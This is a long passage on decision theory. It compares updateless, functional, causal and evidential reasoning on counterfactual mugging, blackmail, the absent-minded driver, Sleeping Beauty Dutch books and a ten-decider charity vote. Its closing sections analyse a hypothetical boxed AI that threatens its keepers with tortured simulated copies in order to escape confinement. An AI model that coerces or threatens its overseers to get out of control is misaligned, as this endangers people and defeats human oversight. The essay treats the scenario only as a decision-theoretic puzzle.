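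The non-anthropic problem can be recast as a game for a million people, using the same coin. On heads, Omega asks all of them to choose, and humanity survives only if they all choose H. On tails, it asks one person at random, and humanity survives only if that person chooses T. If everybody's policy is to choose H, humanity survives with probability 0.001. If k ≥ 1 people have a policy of choosing T, it survives with probability 0.999 × k/1,000,000, which is highest when everybody has that policy. But anyone who hears the question and updates becomes about 99.9 percent confident of heads, because her chance of hearing it on tails was one in a million. If she also assumes that everybody answers alike, H looks far better to her. Fallenstein calls this the "probably counterfactual mugging", because the observation makes the worlds where choosing T helps very improbable without ruling all of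 them out.

The model doesn't represent who actually experiences what, so it can't be used to explain why someone who has just heard "heads" should care about tails. Fallenstein explains this with the idea of an l-zombie, or logical zombie, a person who could have existed but doesn't. A program would compute this person's thoughts if anybody ran it, but nobody does. The program would output "I am having experiences, so I must be real" if it were run on the right input. In the tails world, the agent who hears "heads" is an l-zombie. Omega's prediction still depends on what that agent would choose, so the l-zombie's decision determines whether humanity survives.

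Fallenstein doesn't conclude that people should doubt their own existence. If everybody infers "I exist" from having experiences, all the people who exist are right. The l-zombies, who are wrong, do harm only in cases like this one, where something real depends on what an l-zombie would decide. So the agent should believe that the coin landed heads, choose T, and be deeply sad about it.

Some readers objected that a program nobody runs has no output, and that if Omega runs it, the person is no longer an l-zombie. Others answered that one can know what a program would return without running it. Somebody who has seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can predict that it will turn 10,000 into 20,000. This answer is enough for the argument, which needs only a prediction that depends on the agent's reasoning. But if that is all the argument needs, the l-zombies add little to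 it. They vividly illustrate that the agent's reasoning has effects where nobody is conscious of it, but defenders of UDT already believed this. An opponent who is sure that he is real gets no new reason to care about those effects.

A reader pointed out that someone might care only about the world he lives in and be indifferent between good and bad outcomes in worlds where Omega never approached him. Given those preferences, he will choose H, as *SUDT* recommends. Fallenstein accepted this but thought that few people have such preferences on reflection. To test this, Fallenstein imagined being an l-zombie that could still influence the real world, and concluded that one wouldn't stop caring about that world.

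Fallenstein also had a technical reason to distrust indifference to worlds in which one doesn't exist. Suppose Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a certain button. An agent that assigns zero utility to all worlds without it will press the button if its life would have positive utility. Adding the same constant to every utility shouldn't change an agent's preferences, but here adding a constant only to the utilities of worlds containing the agent would change its decision. Ordinary updating doesn't depend on such a constant, so it differs from this indifference.

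In the same discussion, Dai was less confident, writing that he was "not totally sure" that UDT solved counterfactual mugging correctly. His reason was that human selfishness seemed closely related to the intuition behind choosing H, and UDT has no place for selfishness.

### Good dispositions and the acts they produce

A critic can grant that Clara would be better off as the kind of person who pays and still deny that she should pay. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell (2010) takes this objection from Derek Parfit, who made it against David Gauthier's view that acts are rational when they come from good dispositions. In one example, Tom always carries out his threats, however much it harms him, and everybody can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, then takes a pill that makes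 him visibly disposed to ignore all threats, and Tom leaves him alone. One day, because of a mental glitch, Tom threatens him again. Joe ignores the threat and they both die. Taking the pill was sensible, but in Chappell's view the final refusal was disastrously foolish.

Chappell adds that rewards can't by themselves show that a disposition is rational. A demon might torture everyone who reasons above a certain standard, and people would then be better off reasoning badly. One reply was that UDT is meant for situations in which outcomes depend on what an agent would do, not on why. The demon punishes a way of thinking, so no choice of act would help, and one can fairly set that case aside. This reply doesn't justify setting Joe's case aside, because Tom responds only to what Joe would do.

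The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the objection at greater length in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent asks what would happen if the theory itself recommended a given act. Schwarz imagines somebody who can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer who is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay. Under FDT the victim refuses, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz answers that the victim *is* being blackmailed, and that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

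The example is less damaging to a policy-chooser than it looks, because $1 is so small compared with ruin. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1 million and that the blackmailer approaches only those he expects to pay. Refusing is then the better policy only if he errs less than about once in a million cases, by the same calculation as for the boxed AI. An updateless victim therefore pays an ordinary blackmailer, even a very shrewd one. Joe too should shine Tom's shoes unless Tom's glitches are extraordinarily rare. UDT leads to ruin in these stories only when almost nobody with the policy is ever ruined. In counterfactual mugging, half of those with a policy of paying end up in Clara's position, but they lose only $100.

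Both sides claim that their agents do better, and Schwarz distinguishes two ways of measuring this. People already facing a blackmailer fare better if they pay, but people known to refuse may fare better over their whole lives because they meet fewer blackmailers. He agrees that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent would look at whole lives. But he thinks a theory of rational choice should be tested on a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, and on that measure selfish CDT agents usually win. He also doubts that an engineer would need FDT, since a CDT agent whose pride makes it prefer bringing down a blackmailer to submitting will also refuse. Such an agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz accepts because he thinks predictors like the one in that problem practically never occur in a world like ours.

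Another of Schwarz's examples links the agent's choice to one made before he existed. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather live miserably than not at all. So under FDT he has children and is miserable. One defender replied that if father and son must decide alike, a childless son could never have faced the choice. Schwarz answered that he had meant the link to be only probable. The example may be more awkward for FDT than the blackmail case, because the man is as certain as he can be that he exists, yet under FDT he still accepts misery to secure his existence.

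The suppositions themselves are also a problem. What a theory recommends in a given problem is a mathematical fact, so asking what would happen if it recommended something else means supposing a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary logic, anything follows from such a falsehood. Schwarz knows of no good account of how to reason from one, and Dai doesn't supply one either, because he leaves his mathematical intuition subroutine unspecified.

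A LessWrong user called dxu argued that the blackmailer's prediction concerns a hypothetical victim, and that someone who is about to refuse should suspect he is that victim rather than the real one. A reader later quoted this comment to Schwarz beneath *On Functional Decision Theory*. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. Fallenstein would point out that the hypothetical Schwarz would be just as sure. Both remarks are true, but they don't settle the disagreement, which is about whether a real person should choose in a way that also suits his hypothetical counterparts.

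People can be drawn to the updateless answer without a theory of hypothetical selves. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that many of his one-boxing students agreed that their reasoning also favoured taking one box when both are transparent, although an EDT agent who can see the money takes both. The students argued that committing to one box makes the million likely to be there. Schwarz finds this argument most convincing when the agent knows about the game in advance. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* makes the same distinction. It argues that an agent that can commit itself before a counterfactual mugging should do so, but one already in the problem should refuse to pay, because the world where the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist".

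Defenders of updateless decision theory reply that Omega's prediction depended only on what Clara would do, not on whether she had signed a contract. If she would pay without a contract, she gets the prize on heads just as she would with one. This is correct about how payers fare on average, but the critic never denied that. The reply persuades only those who already think that Clara's reason for making a commitment is also a reason to act as though she had made it.

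### Odds that the agent may never have held

The calculation that leads to $4,950 gives each side of the coin a probability of one half. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where these probabilities come from, and the first answer it considers is that each result had a probability of one half until Omega reported the toss. But Clara heard about the toss and its result at the same moment, so she never assigned a probability of one half to either result of this toss. She has to work out what she would have believed if she had known about the game but not the result. A rough answer is enough, because paying is the better policy whenever the prior probability of heads is above 1/101.

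Her prior about whom she might meet matters more. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader introduced No-mega, a being that never asks for anything. It predicts what a person would do if Omega asked for $100, and gives $10,000 to those who would refuse. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p that of meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950(1 − p), and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000p. Refusing is the better policy if p is above about 33 percent.

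One reply was that Clara has now met Omega, so the chance that she is dealing with No-mega is almost zero. Another commenter objected that an updateless agent isn't allowed to reason this way, because the same reasoning would let Clara ignore heads once she has seen tails. A better reply is that for every being that rewards refusal, one can imagine another that rewards payment, and without evidence for either, they roughly cancel out. But whether they cancel depends on the prior, which UDT doesn't supply. Nesov's problem has a clear updateless answer because the story includes Omega in the prior and leaves out No-mega.

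The agent must also decide how far back to go. In another of Fallenstein's cases, the coin was tossed a million years before Clara hears of it, and if it had landed the other way, Omega would have made the sky green. Clara has seen a blue sky all her life, so she could never have expected to gain by committing to pay this Omega. In 2010 Fallenstein concluded that she shouldn't pay. The l-zombie argument later changed Fallenstein's mind, because the Clara who would have grown up under a green sky gets her prize only if the Clara under a blue sky would pay.

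The case separates two arguments that seem to support UDT. One is that an agent able to change itself would choose to become updateless. This argument supports using only the prior the agent has on the day it changes. Suppose Clara becomes updateless on the first of June. She has a reason to bind herself to pay on a coin toss from May if she doesn't yet know the result, but not if she does. An agent that uses a prior from before any observation always pays, even if it has known since childhood that it lost. The wish to change oneself can't justify using that prior.

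A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* wrote that, because of self-modification, most moments of thought in the universe may belong to agents that fixed their priors long ago and no longer update them on anthropic evidence. The commenter found it strange that updating could be correct if so few moments of thought involve it, then suggested that it might be correct only for the few thinkers who still have indexical values.

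Omega could also use a digit of pi that Clara hasn't calculated instead of a coin, as Yudkowsky did in the green rooms. If she then calculates the digit and finds that she is on the losing side, the outcome in which she wins is arithmetically impossible, whereas a coin could have landed the other way. To go on paying, she must choose as if a claim she knows to be false had an even chance of being true. Whether UDT should require this is part of the unsolved problem of logical updatelessness.

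Ruth has none of these difficulties. Before the organiser tossed the coin, she and the other nine all gave it even odds, and the rules exclude a No-mega. She knows what her earlier odds were, though she might still disagree that she should keep choosing by them.

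## How rival decision procedures do on both tests

Ruth would not need UDT if she could choose by her present beliefs and still carry out the best plan. Whether she can do this depends on how she combines her beliefs about her situation with her view of what else changes when she changes her answer. A puzzle from game theory separates these two factors with only one person and no coin.

### The absent-minded driver

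Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another, so he can't plan to act differently at the two.

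A plan to exit gets him 0 and a plan to continue gets him 1. He does better if he leaves the choice to chance at each exit. If he continues with probability p, the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit. He always reaches the first one and reaches the second on two-thirds of his trips, so three-fifths of his arrivals are at the first exit. Under SIA, his credence that he is at the first exit is also 3/5. Exiting is therefore worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. The value of continuing depends on what he expects to do if he comes to another exit. Suppose he expects to follow the plan. Then continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, for an average of 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The two acts are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from the plan, even though he has updated.

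If he thinks he is choosing for both exits at once, he will want to change the plan. With his credence still at 3/5, he would now prefer to continue with a probability of only 1/3, which he values at 1.8. But if he followed that plan, three-quarters of his arrivals would be at the first exit, and with a credence of 3/4 he would want to change it again. The only plan he would have no reason to change is to continue with probability 4/9. Valued from the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19, less than he would get by tossing a coin at each exit.

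Piccione and Rubinstein found both ways of reasoning at the exit intuitive but neither universally valid. They noted that the states of the world in standard decision theory don't depend on what the agent does, whereas the driver can be at the second exit only because of what he did at the first. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ, but there is no paradox or inconsistency. The calculation that gives 1.6 for both acts supports this reply, provided the driver controls only what he does at the exit in front of him.

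### Which beliefs go with which theory

A driver who takes his behaviour at the other exit as given is following CDT. Under EDT, his choice of p here is evidence that he uses the same p at the other exit. It is also evidence about where he is, since a driver who continues more often reaches the second exit more often. With SIA, he is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + p) and at the second with probability p/(1 + p), so he values p at

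[(4p − 3p²) + p(4 − 3p)] / (1 + p).

This is highest when p is about 0.53. If he uses SSA with his own arrivals on a single trip as the reference class, each possible trip keeps the probability it had at the bar. He then values p at 4p − 3p², as he did when he made the plan, and chooses p = 2/3.

Sleeping Beauty's bets follow the same pattern. Her stake in the table is the most she will pay at each waking for a bet that returns 1 if the coin landed heads. The driver's figure is the probability of continuing that he has no reason to change.

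| Procedure | Driver continues with probability | Value of this from the bar | Beauty's highest stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1/3 |
| CDT with SSA | 0.74 | 1.32 | 1/2 |
| EDT with SIA | 0.53 | 1.28 | 1/5 |
| EDT with SSA | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1/3 |

The top and bottom rows match the best plans made in advance. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes a general proof of this agreement by the philosopher R. A. Briggs, published in 2010. Let Cr(W) be the probability of a world W before the experiment, N the number of times Beauty wakes in it, and X what one bet pays her there. Under CDT with SIA, her credence in W is proportional to Cr(W) × N and she counts the payoff X once. Under EDT with SSA, her credence is Cr(W) and she counts N payoffs, because she expects to bet the same way at every waking. In both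 cases she accepts if

Σ Cr(W) × N × X > 0, summed over all worlds W.

Briggs also proved that an agent who bets this way is immune to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

The other two combinations are vulnerable to a sure loss. Hitchcock's bookie charges Beauty 15 on Sunday for a bet that returns 30 on tails. At every waking, he charges her 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads. If she combines CDT with a credence of 1/2, each bet looks fair to her, and a tiny bonus would make her accept them all. On heads she loses 15 and gains 10, and on tails she gains 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 either way. An EDT agent with the same credence declines the waking bets because they would lose her 20 in total on tails and gain her only 10 on heads.

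A Beauty who combines EDT with a credence of 1/3 in heads loses money on a different pair of bets. A bet placed on Sunday wins her 15 on heads and loses her 15 on tails, and a bet placed at each waking loses her 20 on heads and wins her 5 on tails. The second bet looks fair to her, since 1/3 × 20 equals 2/3 × 2 × 5, but she again loses 5 overall whichever way the coin lands.

### A sure loss for evidential reasoners

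Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. In Conitzer's variant, she wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and can see the colour of her room. As in the original problem, she doesn't remember Monday when she wakes on Tuesday. One coin toss decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

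Before the experiment, a bookie charges her 20 for a bet that pays 42 if the second coin gives grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he charges her 24 for a bet that pays 33 if the coin gives the opposite colour. She loses 2 either way. If the coin gives grey, she makes the second bet once and gets 22 − 24 = −2. If it gives the opposite colour, she makes the second bet twice and gets −20 + 9 + 9 = −2.

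She accepts the first bet because its average payout is 21. Now suppose that she wakes in a white room. Three of the four combinations of coins include a white room, and each includes it exactly once. SIA gives each a probability of 1/3, and so does SSA if the reference class is all her wakings. The second coin has therefore chosen the opposite colour with probability 2/3. Under CDT, the bet is worth ⅔ × 33 = 22, which is less than its price, so she declines. Under EDT, she expects that if she accepts here she also accepts in a black room, because nothing about the bets favours one colour over the other. Accepting is then worth

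⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4,

so she accepts. She would reason the same way in a black room, and she loses 2 for certain.

Before the experiment, a policy of accepting the second bet has an expected value of ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3. Conitzer attributes the difference to a biased selection of cases. In the white room, Beauty counts what she would win in black rooms, but only in worlds that also contain a white room. She therefore leaves out the world with a black room on Monday and a grey room on Tuesday, which is the only one where accepting in a black room loses money.

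An EDT agent could resist the argument by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. This might be reasonable if a brain scan had shown that she uses separate parts of her brain in rooms of different colours. But the scan might equally have shown that colour doesn't influence her decisions, and Conitzer needs the argument to work in only one version of the story. It works even if she is only 99 percent confident that her two choices would match.

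She could also avoid the loss by using a narrower reference class. If SSA counts only wakings in white and black rooms, her probability that the second coin chose the opposite colour falls to 1/2. Accepting the bet is then worth −3, so she declines. Conitzer finds it hard to justify excluding the grey room except by pointing to the bets, and hard to accept that her beliefs should depend on what the bookie offers.

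The bookie doesn't exploit any information that Beauty lacks. He could sleep and wake when she does, with the same loss of memory, and she could know his whole strategy from the beginning. The argument doesn't depend on memory loss either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins, White and Black, who share a bank account and want to maximize its balance. Only White wakes with probability 1/4, only Black with probability 1/4, and both, in separate rooms, with probability 1/2. They split the first bet. When White wakes, she is 2/3 confident that Black is awake too, and under EDT she values the second bet at 4, as before. Black does the same, and their account loses 2 whatever happens.

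Conitzer is more cautious about calling the twins irrational, since rational people can do badly as a group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two prisoners each gain by betraying the other, though both would do better if neither did. But the twins, unlike the prisoners, want exactly the same thing.

### The pairings applied to the ten deciders

The twins' problem closely resembles Ruth's. White is certain to wake if both twins wake and has a 1/2 chance of waking if only one does, just as the organiser is more likely to pick Ruth when there are more deciders. White and Ruth each get evidence from an ordinary random event, and each departs from the best plan if she then treats her choice as everyone's. Under EDT with SIA, Ruth therefore says "yea".

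Conitzer's explanation of why Briggs's pairing breaks down also fits Ruth. An agent who combines EDT with SSA makes two mistakes by the standards of CDT with SIA. She counts her act once for every situation like her own, and she fails to give a world more weight for containing more situations that she can't tell from her own. The mistakes cancel if the situations like her own are exactly the ones she can't tell apart from it. The deciders' situations are alike, but each decider can easily tell hers from the others because she knows her own name, so the mistakes don't cancel.

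SSA can still give Ruth a probability of 50 percent if its reference class contains only deciders. On heads, a randomly chosen decider is Ruth with probability 1/10. On tails, Ruth is one of the nine deciders with probability 9/10, and a random choice among them picks her with probability 1/9, so the overall probability is again 1/10. Learning that she is this decider therefore doesn't change her probability of tails. Under EDT, she values "yea" at $550 and "nay" at $700, so she says "nay", as planned. If the reference class includes all ten participants, a random participant is a decider with probability 1/10 on heads and 9/10 on tails. Learning that she is a decider then raises her probability of tails to 90 percent, and she says "yea".

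If Ruth uses the narrow reference class, she stays at 50 percent while the journalist who asks about her moves to 90, and she no longer has a reason to guess "tails" when she bets her own money. This difficulty doesn't arise in Sleeping Beauty, because a Beauty who stays at 1/2 isn't ignoring the result of a draw. Ruth's problem is therefore harder for EDT, which can recommend "nay" in this way only if she gives up a belief that hardly anybody disputes.

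Game theorists sometimes treat a group like these ten people as a single player, which suggests another escape. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an interpretation from the 1950s in which an absent-minded player stands for an organisation whose members share its interests but can't communicate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, likewise treat a team as a single forgetful player. Ruth's group can be such a player, but there are two ways to describe what the player knows. If it knows which member is answering, it faces each situation at most once in a game. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) observes that CDT and EDT coincide in such games, and so do the versions of the 1/3 and 1/2 rules that it pairs with them. They coincide because an act in these games is evidence only about acts in the same situation. A Ruth who followed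 EDT in this way would hold the other answers fixed, keep her 90 percent, and say "nay" if she expected the others to.

If the player doesn't know which member is answering, it faces the same situation once on heads and nine times on tails, like a driver who may pass nine identical exits. EDT with SSA then values "yea" at $550 and "nay" at $700, so it recommends "nay". But Ruth knows who she is, and this description leaves out the fact that raised her credence in tails to 90 percent. The first description keeps that fact but denies that her answer is any evidence about people who reason just as she does.

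*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* counts sure losses among the main objections to an EDT agent that updates, but defends such an agent anyway. It distinguishes this agent from an updateless one, which takes whatever act belongs to the policy with the highest ex ante value. The dispute between SIA and SSA does not affect what the updateless agent does. If Ruth followed the updateless version of EDT, she would say "nay". She could still believe that tails is 90 percent likely, but her choice would no longer depend on that belief.

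### Best plans and other stable plans

Causal reasoning does better on Ruth's problem, and the driver's case shows why. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an agent never has reason to depart from the best plan if its beliefs match the long-run proportions and it expects to follow the plan on every other occasion. Continuing instead of exiting gains the driver 4 − 3p at the first exit and loses him 3 at the second, which he reaches with probability p. The weighted total is 4 − 6p, which is the slope of 4p − 3p², the value of the plan from the bar. So a driver who updates in this way is in effect checking whether a small change of plan would have been worth making, and at the best plan it would not.

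The same holds for the ten deciders. If everybody plans "nay", the plan's value at first falls at a rate of $3,450 per unit of probability as the chance of saying "yea" rises from zero. There are five deciders on average, and a fifth of $3,450 is $690, which is how much worse "yea" looks than "nay" to a causal Ruth who expects the others to say "nay".

A plan can pass this test without being the best one. Suppose the first exit is worth 1 to the driver, the second 0 and the motel 3. His best plan is always to continue. But if he is used to exiting, he knows he must be at the first exit, and he expects that if he continued, he would leave at the second and get nothing. So he exits and gets 1. Ruth's group can get stuck at "yea" in the same way, because two patterns of choice are self-sustaining under CDT.

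This can't happen in additive games, as defined in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015; *de se* beliefs are beliefs about oneself). In these games, the agent's acts don't affect how often it wakes or what it knows at later wakings, and each act's effect on the total payoff doesn't depend on the other acts. Conitzer proves that an agent that combines CDT with the 1/3 rule gets the highest possible ex ante value in every additive game, while CDT with the 1/2 rule sometimes falls short. Separate bets are additive, but the ten-person problem isn't, because if one of nine deciders switches from "nay" to "yea", the charity loses $700 when the other eight say "nay" and gains $1,000 when they say "yea".

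Conitzer's interest in additive games came from James Shaw's argument against the 1/3 rule. In Shaw's game, Beauty wakes once on heads and four times on tails, and presses Left or Right each time. Always pressing Left earns her $250 on average and always pressing Right earns $200, yet under CDT with the 1/3 rule she presses Right. Conitzer answers with a game that has no coin, so her credences about a coin can't explain the result. Beauty wakes three times and can't tell the days apart. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice, and $100 if all three times. Suppose she assumes that she presses the same button on both of the other days. If that button is Left, pressing Right now raises her payoff from $200 to $300, and if it is Right, pressing Right now raises her payoff from nothing to $100. She therefore presses Right every day and gets $100,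 although always pressing Left would have earned her $200.

The example depends on her other two choices matching. If she can randomise separately each day, her best plan is to press Right about 15 percent of the time, which is worth about $221. A Beauty who expects to do this on the other days is indifferent today, as Piccione and Rubinstein's result requires. But always pressing Right is also stable, so she may still end up with $100.

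Conitzer then adds a biased coin that almost always leads to the same game. With probability 1 percent, Beauty instead gets $100 each time she presses Left. If she has the probabilities right, she presses Right. If she has them backwards and thinks the simpler game is 99 percent likely, she presses Left and earns about $201 on average instead of $99. Her higher earnings don't make her mistaken belief correct. For the same reason, an evidential Ruth who stays at 50 percent and says "nay" does not show that 50 percent is the right probability of tails.

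*Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that every game with imperfect recall, including those with several players, has at least one equilibrium under CDT. A causal reasoner therefore always has a stable plan available, but the plan may not be a good one.

None of these results helps a causal agent whose choice matters only through a prediction made elsewhere. Such an agent can do well if it thinks it may be the predictor's simulation, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggested, but without a simulation CDT can still be exploited. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents two scenarios in which a CDT agent voluntarily loses money. In the first, the agent makes a single choice and loses money on average, and the second extends this to a Dutch book over time. There are therefore Dutch books against both theories, so producing another would not be enough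 to settle the argument between them.

### The simulation threat under each procedure

If the boxed AI makes its copies in advance and threatens every keeper, the game is additive for a keeper who weighs everyone's losses equally, because each answer has a separate effect. CDT with SIA therefore recommends the same choice as UDT. So does EDT with either SIA or SSA, because the keeper knows what the world is like and is unsure only who he is.

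The procedures give different answers when the AI threatens only keepers it expects to yield, and there are enough copies that yielding is the smaller loss once it has made the threat. If the AI bases its prediction on the keeper's letters and habits, he yields under both CDT and EDT, whichever rule he uses for his beliefs. He refuses under UDT, which still counts the worlds where the AI stays silent.

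The result changes if the AI first threatens a single simulated keeper and makes 100 million copies only if he yields. A causal keeper who expects all his other selves to refuse can infer that he is the one on trial, since nobody else would hear the threat. He refuses, because then nothing further happens, whereas if he yielded, the AI would threaten the others, who would refuse and suffer for it. But if he expects the others to yield, he is almost certainly one of the 100 million copies, and he yields because refusing would only get him tortured. He faces the same two stable patterns as Ruth. An evidential keeper compares the patterns as wholes and refuses, because if he refuses, only the trial keeper ever hears the threat and the AI harms nobody, whereas if he yields, the AI gets out.

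The table assumes that the keeper cares equally about everyone's losses, that there are 100 million copies, and that the AI threatens only those it expects to yield and is almost always right about who will.

| Procedure | The boxed AI's threat | The ten deciders |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | Yields if the AI predicts without simulating him. If it tests a simulated keeper, refuses provided he expects his other selves to refuse. | "Nay" if she expects the other deciders to say "nay"; "yea" if she expects them to say "yea". |
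| EDT with SIA | Yields if the AI predicts without simulating him. Refuses if it tests a simulated keeper whose answer matches his. | "Yea" if her answer is evidence of what the other deciders say. |
| EDT with SSA | The same as EDT with SIA. | If her answer is evidence of what the others say: "yea" with all ten people in the reference class, "nay" with only deciders in it. |
| UDT | Refuses in both cases, if his prior gives little weight to AIs that threaten everybody. | "Nay" if the others' policies are linked to hers and all ten start with the same odds. |
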